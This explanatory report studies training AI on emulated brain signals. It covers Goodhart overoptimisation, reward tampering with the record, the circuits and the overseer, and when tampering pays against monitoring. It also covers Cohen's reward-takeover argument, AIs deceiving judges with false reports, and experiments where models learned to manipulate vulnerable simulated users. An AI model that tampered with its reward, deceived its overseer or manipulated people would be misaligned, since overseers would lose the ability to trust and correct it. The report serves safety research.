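These results depend on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 10,000 also triggers an enormous misreading unrelated to its value. These misreadings vary so much in size that the answer with the largest one always scores highest, however bad it is. Whenever a misreading occurs, the top-scoring answer is effectively a random one, worth 0 on average.

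| Answers compared | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, with rare misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.00 |

Engineers would hardly notice the difference with 100 answers, but with 100,000 an enormous misreading is almost certain and the entire gain disappears, even though the winning score is higher than with fewer answers. A decoder with this fault could also pass an ordinary accuracy test, since it would go badly wrong only once in 10,000 answers.

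Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then extreme selection brings the average true value back to where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection for such errors. If the measure and the goal have correlation $\rho$, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than

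$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1}$$

With a correlation of 0.99, engineers could justify keeping the top 14%, but no smaller fraction. Keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and no decoder of human satisfaction comes close to that.

When errors are heavy-tailed, optimising the signal can lower the true value, not just fail to raise it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the value. If both are normal and value varies more than error, the true value still rises without limit. But the paper also constructs a heavy-tailed example in which the worst outcomes tend to have the largest errors, and the true value falls to its minimum. Brain signals could plausibly behave like this, since the manipulation in an answer that makes the woman's circuits respond so strongly might also make that answer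 worse for her than a random one.

Neurons can fire only so fast, so the signal can't be infinitely large, but a decoder can still produce an absurd estimate from an unusual pattern of ordinary firing rates. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two reward models that score text, but this is only weak evidence about a decoder of brain activity.

### What happens to real reward models

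Gao and colleagues measured Goodhart's law directly in 2022. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

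The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. To describe the pattern, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $K$, which measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average of the logarithm that Donoso's formula penalises. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

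Here $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later. Both vary with the reward model and the method of optimisation, and are unrelated to the symbols in Donoso's formula. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data made the decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models hardly did better than chance.

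Normal errors alone can't explain the decline, because they would let the gold score keep rising. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, as the language model began to write answers unlike those in the training data. They note that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In this report's terms, they measured something like decoding error but not signal error.

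Some methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation happens with these methods too, and that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits it well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

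The amount of preference data determines how far it is worth optimising, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted drift. They tested how the gain depends on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers to each test question. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gain when the labels were free of noise. It also fitted well when about a third of the labels were wrong, at 95 to 96%.

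An emulation could supply vast numbers of comparisons, but going from 1,000 to a million only doubles $\log M$, which would raise the gain by about 41%. Extra comparisons also wouldn't remove signal error. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their law on human preferences.

### Limiting the damage

The usual safeguard is to penalise drift from a reference model, as Donoso's formula does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues' law suggests increasing the permitted drift with the logarithm of the amount of data.

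But a limit on drift can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a trillion gets a reading of a million by mistake. If training makes that answer appear once in 100,000 answers, the average reading rises by 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers. Nearly all the AI's answers are the same as before, so the true value has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies like this always exist when rewards are heavy-tailed, though they don't think training would necessarily find them.

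Capping the readings works better against this fault. In the example with rare misreadings, engineers could treat every reading above 3 as 3 and choose at random among the answers that reach it. The chosen answer would then be worth about 1.74 on average, whether the AI wrote 1,000 answers or 100,000. That is less than the 2.07 from the best of 1,000 without a cap, but it doesn't collapse as the number of answers grows. A cap does little against flattery, which could easily bring a mediocre answer up to the limit.

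Engineers could also combine several signals, which Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest might make the measures more robust, though they leave the method for future research. If four signals had independent errors, each as large as the error in the normal example, averaging them would raise the true value of the best of 1,000 from 2.29 to 2.90. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would raise it only to 2.54.

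Signals from one brain would probably share many errors. Flattery, for example, might raise dopamine activity, vmPFC activity and pleasant feeling all at once. It would make more sense to combine signals that fail in different ways, such as a value signal and an error response, or to require a good score on each. Even then, an AI could learn to exploit any weakness they all shared.

Fresh data help reduce extremal errors. Engineers could pause training, run the woman on the AI's latest answers, and refit the decoder and reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this $k$ times, at equal intervals, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. An emulation would make the extra readings relatively easy to get. But refitting to the same signal would only make the reward model better at predicting that signal, so signal error would remain.

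The most useful check is to keep some of the woman's stated judgments out of training. At regular intervals, engineers would ask her to rate a random sample of the AI's latest answers and compare her ratings with the readings. If true ratings had a standard deviation of 1, then with about 200 answers from each of two stages, a fall of 0.2 in the average rating would equal two standard errors. Engineers could then stop training near the peak in true ratings. Without such a check, early stopping is mostly guesswork, since the readings may keep rising long after the answers have started to get worse.

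Her quick ratings are also flawed, and flattery may raise both the ratings and the readings. It would be better to let her think about each sampled answer for an hour, or discuss it with somebody who disagrees. This would take more running time, but only for a few hundred answers. Engineers should also avoid using the same sample to choose among thousands of versions of the AI, because the held-out judgments would then become a target too.

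Overoptimisation can make her considered judgments of the answers become less favourable while the readings keep rising. An engineer who sees this pattern might be tempted to believe the readings, because the proposal's appeal was that a recording might reveal something she wouldn't say. Unless independent evidence supports the readings, the sensible response is to stop training and ask her what is wrong with the answers.

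## When the AI can alter the circuits that produce its reward

An AI that searches for answers the woman overrates exploits her brain as it is. It could also raise its reward by changing her brain so that ordinary answers please her more. This is reward tampering, which means raising reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task.

### Electrodes and levers

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats quickly became addicted to the lever and forgot to eat and sleep. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) cites this experiment as a real case of tampering.

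People have done much the same. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and tinkered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged others to keep it from her, but soon demanded it back.

Frequent pressing could reflect wanting without liking. The patient's pleas are more informative, because she kept raising the signal even though part of her wanted to leave it alone.

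The rats and the patient suffered the harm from the stimulation themselves. An AI trained on an emulated woman's readings would gain from overstimulating her, and her exhaustion would not reduce its reward unless it also lowered the readings.

### The record, the circuits and the person

An AI could tamper in three places:

- **The record.** It could change the number after her brain has produced it, for example where the training computer stores it. The woman herself would be unaffected.
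- **The emulated circuits.** An emulation is data on a computer, so a program with permission to edit that data could change her brain directly.
- **The person.** It could change her through what she reads, as books and conversations change anyone. It might lower her expectations or make her dependent on praise.

Ordinary computer security would help protect the record and the circuits. Engineers could run the emulation on a separate machine and rerun old answers to check that they still give the same readings. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as AI becomes more capable. Security also can't stop the AI from influencing the woman through the answers she has to judge.

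### When tampering pays

Suppose an AI works for 100 steps and its reward is the sum of the woman's readings. Honest work reads 0.6 a step, for a total of 60. The AI could instead spend five steps, at a reading of zero, shifting her set point, the quality at which her circuits register satisfaction. If every later step then reads 0.95, the total is

$$5 \times 0 + 95 \times 0.95 = 90.25$$

Tampering yields much more reward, even though the work is no better. Over $T$ steps, however, it beats honest work only if $0.95(T-5) > 0.6T$, which requires at least 14 steps. An AI that considered only the next ten steps would get more reward by working honestly.

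The attempt might also fail. If failure only wastes the five steps, a 10% chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile, since the expected total is $57 + 0.1 \times 33.25 \approx 60.3$. If engineers catch every failed attempt and end the task with no reward, the AI needs about a 66% chance of success. Good monitoring can therefore remove much of the incentive, if the AI expects the monitoring to work.

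### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues study these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what can affect what. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else. In the woman's case, two of the paths would be:

answer → the son and his father → her reading

answer → her circuits → her reading

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can do so and this would increase its reward. This is possible only for things on a directed path from its decisions to its reward. The engineers want the AI to earn reward along the upper path, but the lower path may give it a reason to change her. A diagram without such a path proves that the incentive is absent, but a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the agent's influence along it may not increase its reward.

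The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can correct the mistake by visiting the user, or step on special tiles that change what rocks and diamonds are worth. Different designs behave differently:

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
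|---|---|
| Reward from whichever function is in place at the time | Makes both objects valuable and collects both |
| Reward by today's function, allowing for how a changed function would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward by today's function, planning as if that function will always guide it | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
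| Reward by the intended function, which it learns about from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Reward by the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that scores the future by its current reward function has no reason to make that function more generous, because a later change wouldn't raise the score it assigns now. But if the agent plans for the possibility that the function will change, it has a reason to prevent changes, including corrections. An agent that plans as though its current function will always guide it has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

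### Scoring with a snapshot

An old snapshot of the woman's emulation could serve as today's function, much as it could act as the judge in Hibbard's 2015 proposal. Suppose the AI spends five steps shifting the running emulation's set point, but the unaltered snapshot scores the work. Each of the remaining 95 steps still scores 0.6, for a total of $95 \times 0.6 = 57$. Honest work over all 100 steps scores 60, so tampering now lowers the AI's total.

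This works only if the snapshot doesn't value the change itself. Everitt and colleagues assume that a reward function scores the state of the world regardless of what later reward functions will be like, but a person may well care about that. If the woman values her own contentment, her snapshot might approve of a future in which she is easier to please. Tampering would win again if the snapshot rated the later steps just slightly above 0.63 instead of 0.6.

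They also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. But her brain also controls what she says, which engineers may act on. An AI could therefore gain by making her more trusting, even if all the readings came from a snapshot. To make the reward function private again, engineers would have to keep the running woman's opinions from affecting anything the AI could benefit from, so they couldn't use much of what she could tell them.

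### What the snapshot sees

The AI can still mislead an unaltered judge. Suppose the snapshot scores the AI by reading a report on how the father and son are getting on. If the AI writes the report, it can describe a reconciliation that never happened, and her circuits would respond normally to the false information.

Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's input. One of their examples is a self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived. When an agent and its reward function share observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them too. But the AI and the woman would see different things, so the AI could deceive her without confusing itself.

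One solution is to reward an agent only if its whole history of actions and observations matches a correct way of doing the task. This works in principle, but engineers who knew the correct way could usually just program the agent to follow it.

Another approach, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the AI for what it believes about the world. An AI that had invented the reconciliation would presumably not believe it had happened, so the invention would earn no reward. But the snapshot would need an accurate translation of the AI's beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in a reconciliation as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A translation made for the old model would then turn the new model's 90% confidence into 10%.

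### Whether an AI would learn to seek the reading

All these designs specify how an agent should score the future, but an AI that learns from experience what brings reward might reach its own conclusion about how to score it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an idealised agent can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to.

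Suppose the woman's readings rise whenever an answer helps a family. The AI could conclude either that it is rewarded for helping families or that it is rewarded for high readings. Past experience fits both explanations. If the AI tests them by raising a reading without helping anyone, it still gets the reward, so no observation can refute the second explanation.

The AI doesn't have to be confident in this view to act on it. In the 100-step example, giving it a 10% probability was enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Over 1,000 steps, a probability of less than 1% would be enough.

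In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It isn't strongly biased against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
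5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

Cohen concludes that a long-term planning agent of this kind would take control of its reward and eventually cause everyone's death. He puts the overall chance of an existential catastrophe above 35%, based on his own estimates of how often the assumptions would fail and how well people would prevent dangerous systems.

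Some designs deliberately break one of the assumptions. With a short planning horizon, for example, an AI gives up relatively more of its expected reward when it runs a test. Cohen has also proposed physically isolating an AI with its human operator until each task ends. This would be much easier if the operator were an emulation, since both would be software. Isolation would also leave the AI alone with the person whose reactions determine its reward.

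Cohen rejects much of Everitt and colleagues' solution. He argues that an agent that scores the future by today's reward function would still try to control the observations that go into it, and that their remedy would require a perfect model of the world. This is a serious problem for such snapshot scoring, because protecting the function from changes does not ensure that the observations it receives are accurate.

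The best-known objection is that a trained AI may not be seeking reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimiser trained to eat pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner's argument concerns training methods that adjust behaviour directly from rewards, without a model of the world. These methods make rewarded behaviour more likely but don't necessarily produce an agent that cares about reward.

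Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without seeking reward deliberately. If an AI gets 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games, it has to find out what earns points and then pursue that. His opponents point out that people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen answers that evolution also gave people innate drives, so they aren't pure reinforcement learners.

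Both could be right about different systems. A language model in preference tuning resembles Turner's case, while an agent that learns from the woman's readings over months resembles Cohen's. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that good behaviour in training might not last. They compare the AI to a bear cub that performs tricks to earn fish until it is strong enough to take them. They note that existing models have shown weak forms of reward tampering in artificial scenarios, though this isn't evidence that a model would tamper with its reward whenever it could.

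An AI can also learn to influence its overseer without knowing it. If a hundred answers earn one combined score, training may reinforce an early answer that made the woman more receptive to the rest. Scoring each answer from a fresh snapshot would remove that benefit, although the start of a long answer could still make her more receptive to its end.

### When an AI overrides someone's preferences

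The tampering described so far raises a reading, but an AI that tries to satisfy the woman's values directly can also have a reason to change her. Armstrong and Mindermann model this with an agent that can either leave a person alone or replace her behaviour with whatever best serves some other reward function. They say the agent overrides her preferences if it puts her in a situation where her regret is high, meaning that her behaviour serves her original reward function much worse than it could have.

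Suppose the woman would earn 60 by her own values if the AI left her alone. The AI could turn her into someone who wants only small talk. The new woman would earn 100 by her new values and 59.8 by the old ones. The AI is 99% sure that the old values are the right measure, but gives a 1% chance that the new ones count once she has them. Overriding her is then worth

$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 59.8 \approx 60.2$$

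The AI gains even though it thinks the change is almost certainly wrong. This works only if the AI can find a change that scores very highly by the unlikely measure and does little harm by the likely one. A designer could rule out credit for new values, but the AI could still gain if the emulated person makes mistakes. If her mistakes reduce her total to 50, making her perfectly rational about her existing values would add 10.

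That could involve taking over her mind, even though it might sound like help. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. The model also has no neutral baseline, so even failing to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her. An earlier snapshot is an obvious baseline, but anything she learned afterwards would then look like a departure from her values.

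### How much conversation can change people

Some models trained on users' reactions have already learned to influence those users. In a mild case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behave normally with the rest. Real people might respond differently, but the experiment suggests that an average rating could hide serious harm to a few overseers.

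AI can also change people's opinions when they know it is trying to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when these experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. AI also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

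Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Engineers could impose similar limits on anything the woman reads, though the AI could then explain less.

Covert influence appears much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

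| Kind of persuasion | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, covert | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the covert effect kept adding up at the same rate, it would take about 85 weeks to match the effect of one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that the large effects seen in studies occur outside them.

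The woman is less protected than a voter, who can ignore a chatbot. But neither experiment measured whether persuasion made people rate the AI's later answers more highly. Someone might change their mind about a tax and remain just as critical of bad writing, so we can't infer from these results how easily an AI could shift the woman's set point.

Warnings can help people resist persuasion by an AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before talking to an AI that tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group also learned the AI's motives. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its influence. Participants each discussed one of 60 British policy positions, and the disclosure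 included the chatbot's exact instructions. Engineers could similarly tell the woman what earns the AI reward, but if the warning made her distrust every argument, she would also miss good ones.

### Separating the action from the judgment

Engineers can also ask the overseer about an action other than the one that influenced her. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world for studying reward tampering. The world stores reward in the arrangement of objects, such as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can corrupt its reward by moving them. The agent can also ask for feedback on actions it hasn't taken.

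Some of the same researchers used such questions in a method called decoupled approval. The AI draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks the overseer to judge the other. Training changes only how likely the AI is to take the judged action.

Suppose the woman would rate an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4. But flattery puts her in a good mood, which adds 0.3 to her next rating. The AI currently flatters her half the time.

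| What she rates | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer she has just received | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A separate proposal, after receiving either kind of answer | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Rating the answer she received would teach the AI to flatter. With separate proposals, her good mood raises both averages by 0.15, and honesty keeps its lead. In general, let $a$ be the action the AI takes, $q$ the proposal it asks about, $u(q)$ her uninfluenced approval, and $c(a)$ the shift that the action causes. The average training update is

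$$E[(u(q)+c(a))\nabla\log\pi(q)] = E[u(q)\nabla\log\pi(q)] + E[c(a)]\,E[\nabla\log\pi(q)]$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(q)$ is the direction that makes $q$ more likely. Its average is zero, because the probabilities of all the proposals must add up to one. The shift therefore cancels out.

This fails if the influence depends on the proposal. Suppose flattery makes her want more flattery, adding 0.5 to flattering proposals and nothing to honest ones. The flattering proposals then average 0.65, against 0.60 for the honest ones, and the AI learns to flatter her.

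An emulation could do better by judging each proposal from a snapshot that hadn't seen the other one. The action would then have no effect on the judge, though the proposal could still mislead or manipulate her while she read it.

Approval of proposals also limits what an AI can achieve. The woman has to judge an action before she sees its consequences, so the AI learns to do what she finds promising. Cohen argues that this makes the AI no more capable than one that imitates a careful person. That might be adequate for advice about a dying father, but it would seriously limit an AI designing a drug, where the best step might look pointless to her.

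### Letting the overseer learn

A snapshot of the woman's brain can't learn, so if doctors developed a treatment that kept dying patients lucid for longer, she would still judge answers by what she knew when the engineers saved her. The engineers would need to update her, but an AI that expected reward from the updated woman would have a reason to influence what she learned.

An AI would have no such reason if it planned as though today's snapshot would always guide it. It wouldn't prepare for a new snapshot, even though engineers could replace the current one at any time. It might take an irreversible step that the better-informed woman would have asked it to postpone.

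Alternatively, the AI could treat the woman's reactions as evidence about values it can't change. It would then gain from making that evidence more informative, usually by asking good questions. But Everitt and colleagues warn that it might also interrogate her forcefully. If it wrongly assumed her reactions were unreliable, it could dismiss a genuine correction.

Their counterfactual design bases the reward on what she would have come to want if the AI had followed a fixed, safe policy. The AI has to predict this for a living person, but with an emulation, engineers could start a second copy from the same snapshot, keep it away from the AI, and let it spend a year with books and other people. The second copy's judgments would provide the reward.

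The sheltered copy would miss anything that only the AI had discovered. Engineers could check the AI's factual claims and give her the ones they confirmed, but which claims they chose to share would influence her too. They would also need to keep her away from people the AI had already persuaded.

Engineers could use several copies of the woman to help distinguish learning from manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. The engineers could give one copy only the verified facts, another the AI's full argument, and a third the full argument with a strong reply. If the facts alone changed her verdict, she probably learned something. If only the full argument changed it, and the reply reversed the effect, the engineers would have reason to distrust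 the argument.

Even then, the engineers couldn't be certain, because some true ideas take a long explanation and a skilled reply can make someone abandon a good argument. They could let the copies discuss their disagreement before choosing the next overseer from among them, but by then every copy would have heard the AI's argument.

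## Whose brains are read, and on what terms

So far, one woman has judged every answer. An AI that millions of people use would presumably learn from more than one brain, so somebody would have to choose the people, get their agreement, and combine their readings.

### Adding up readings from different brains

Suppose a nurse and a teacher join the woman as emulated readers, and engineers record how fast the same value circuit fires in each of them. When they read the honest answer about the dying father, the woman's circuit fires 28 times a second and the teacher's fires 34 times. This doesn't show that the teacher likes the answer more, because brains differ in how fast their neurons fire at rest and in how strongly other circuits respond to that firing. A reading can be interpreted only by comparing it with the same person's other readings.

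Economists have argued about a similar problem since the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins denied that any observation could show one person getting more satisfaction than another. A person's choices, even among gambles, are the same whether we describe them with a utility function $u$ or with $au + b$, for any positive $a$. A group total is therefore

$$U(x) = \sum_i a_i u_i(x)$$

and the choices don't determine the weights $a_i$. Recording spikes instead of choices doesn't determine them either.

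The obvious remedy is to put everybody on the same scale. Engineers could show each reader a few hundred varied answers, then set that person's lowest reading to 0 and highest to 1. Or they could divide each person's readings by their standard deviation, which measures how much the readings typically vary. Both methods are reasonable, and here they disagree:

| | Woman | Nurse | Teacher | Total |
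|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, spikes per second | 28 | 12 | 34 | |
| Gentle answer, spikes per second | 20 | 15 | 40 | |
| Lowest and highest readings | 10 to 50 | 5 to 25 | 20 to 60 | |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 10 | |
| Honest minus gentle, divided by range | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Honest minus gentle, divided by standard deviation | +1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

The gentle answer wins under the first method and the honest one under the second. Most of the woman's readings are close together, but a few are extreme, and dividing by her range makes her scale depend on those extremes. If her reading of 50 came from a single very moving answer and her next highest was 35, leaving that answer out would raise her scaled gap to $8/25 = 0.32$. The total would become +0.02, and the honest answer would win under the first method too.

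Each method depends on an assumption about interpersonal comparison of utility, meaning how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Dividing by the range assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone, while dividing by the standard deviation assumes this about ordinary ups and downs. If depression has dulled all of the nurse's reactions, either method will scale them up to match everyone else's. That might be fair to her, but it's a moral decision that no recording could show to be correct.

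Human brains are similar enough that we can safely say a burned hand is worse for one person than slight boredom is for another, but not similar enough to settle a gap of 0.10. Engineers could count votes instead, and the gentle answer would win by two to one. Voting needs no common unit, but it gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one, so it discards strength of feeling, which is part of what recordings were supposed to add.

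### A thousand copies of one person

Emulations are easy to copy, so engineers might run the woman a thousand times and treat the results as a large survey. Suppose opinions of an answer vary across the population with a standard deviation of 1, and one person's verdict varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. If engineers run $m$ randomly chosen people $n$ times each, the standard error of the average, as an estimate of the population's opinion, is

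$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{0.25}{mn}}$$

A thousand runs of one person give a standard error of 1.00, while one run each of ten people gives 0.35. The extra runs measure that person's opinion very precisely but provide almost no information about anyone else's.

A total that counted every running copy equally would also give the most influence to whoever paid for the most computing. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises a similar worry about elections, in which one company could create huge numbers of digital "persons" with votes. Giving each original person one share, however many copies are running, would remove the incentive to run extra copies. This works less well for copies that have lived apart for years and come to disagree, since they may by then be different people in the ways that matter for voting.

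Choosing which people to emulate can also change the result, even if nobody looks at their values. Suppose 100 people volunteer, 60 of whom favour honesty with the dying and 40 gentleness. The engineers keep only those whose reactions they can decode reliably. People who favour honesty often feel torn about it, so the decoder works for only half of them, compared with 90% of the others. That leaves 30 people who favour honesty and 36 who favour gentleness, which reverses the majority. The experiment on AI-generated images dropped trials with inconsistent ratings for a similar reason.

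The volunteers wouldn't be typical. The most detailed brain maps come from preserved tissue that researchers cut into thin slices, and if emulation works the same way, the first people emulated may be ones who donated their brains at death. They might have unusual views on questions such as what to tell a dying man.

### If emulations can feel

Engineers who use distress as a penalty need examples of distress. Suppose the AI writes a million answers in training, an emulation of a woman's brain reads each for a minute in a separate run, and one in ten upsets her. The training then causes 100,000 minutes of distress, or about 69 days, if the emulation can feel distress.

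*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, an online essay, argues that an emulated person would matter morally. People matter morally because of their mental states, and an emulation reproduces the computation that produces those states. According to functionalism, mental states depend on what a system computes, not what it is made of, so the emulation would have them too. The essay also considers tormenting a series of emulations for only a few minutes each. Switching to a new one wouldn't make this acceptable, and presumably neither would restarting a single emulation from a snapshot so that no run remembers the last.

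The essay concedes that its argument fails for anyone who rejects functionalism. According to *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, experts are split between those who think conscious AI may be possible soon and those who think consciousness requires biology. The philosopher John Searle made the sceptical case by saying that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside a system, argue that an ordinary computer has the wrong physical organisation to be conscious, even if it simulates a brain perfectly.

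No recording could settle this dispute, because an emulation without feelings would produce the same readings as one with them. If the sceptics are right that emulations feel nothing, engineers could read emotional signals from the woman's emulation without hurting anyone, and those signals would still show how the biological woman would have felt.

In 2014, Anders Sandberg proposed a rule for this uncertainty, the "principle of assuming the most", under which we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, and an emulated person the same protection as a human volunteer. He reasoned that it's better to be needlessly kind to software than to mistreat something that can suffer.

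The rule would greatly restrict this proposal. Sandberg suggested sparing emulated animals all pain by blocking the activity that underlies it, but doing the same for the woman might block the signal the engineers want. An ethics committee would probably also forbid some of the most informative experiments, such as silencing parts of her brain without asking her, or raising simulated infants to see which values they develop.

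Other precautions are easier. An ordinary reward model could screen the answers so that she read only one in 100. If a tenth of those still upset her, her time in distress would fall from 69 days to about 17 hours. The engineers could also end any run in which her distress passed a set limit. But screening would hide from her many of the strange answers on which a reward model most needs correcting.

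How far the precautions should go depends partly on how likely she is to feel anything. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The question was about AI in general, and an emulation seems a stronger candidate than most designed AI. Even at 25%, the unscreened training would cause an expected 17 days of distress. That is enough to justify the easy precautions, and Sandberg's rule seems right for experiments that would be plainly cruel if she could feel them.

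Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both building dangerous AI and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. When an AI is trained on signals from emulated brains, the mistreated system and the dangerous one could be different. An emulated person might suffer to make a designed AI, which may feel nothing, safer for everyone else.

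### What she agreed to

A volunteer might be willing to rate ten thousand answers but not to reveal which one reminded her of an affair. She controls what she discloses in a rating, but a full brain recording would also contain her fears, attractions and prejudices, even those unrelated to the answer.

Engineers could delete the brain activity they didn't need, but they would have a reason to keep it because, as Donoso points out, future discoveries could reveal new signals in existing recordings. He counts this in favour of training on brain data. It also means the woman can't know what she is agreeing to disclose, because nobody yet knows what a decoder will be able to read in twenty years.

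Consent can also change over time. If a woman consents at thirty and engineers save a snapshot of her brain that afternoon, every run starts from a point when she had just agreed, even if the biological woman regrets it at forty. The emulation might also change its mind after an hour of upsetting answers, but the engineers could reload the snapshot, and the next run would start with no memory of the objection.

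If a single objection stopped all the runs, a project of 1,000 independent runs would have about a 63% chance of being stopped ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$), even if each run had only a 0.1% chance of objecting. Letting the engineers ignore objections is worse, since they could restart her until she cooperated. She could set a limit in advance on how many objections should end the project, but her earlier self would still be deciding for her later selves.

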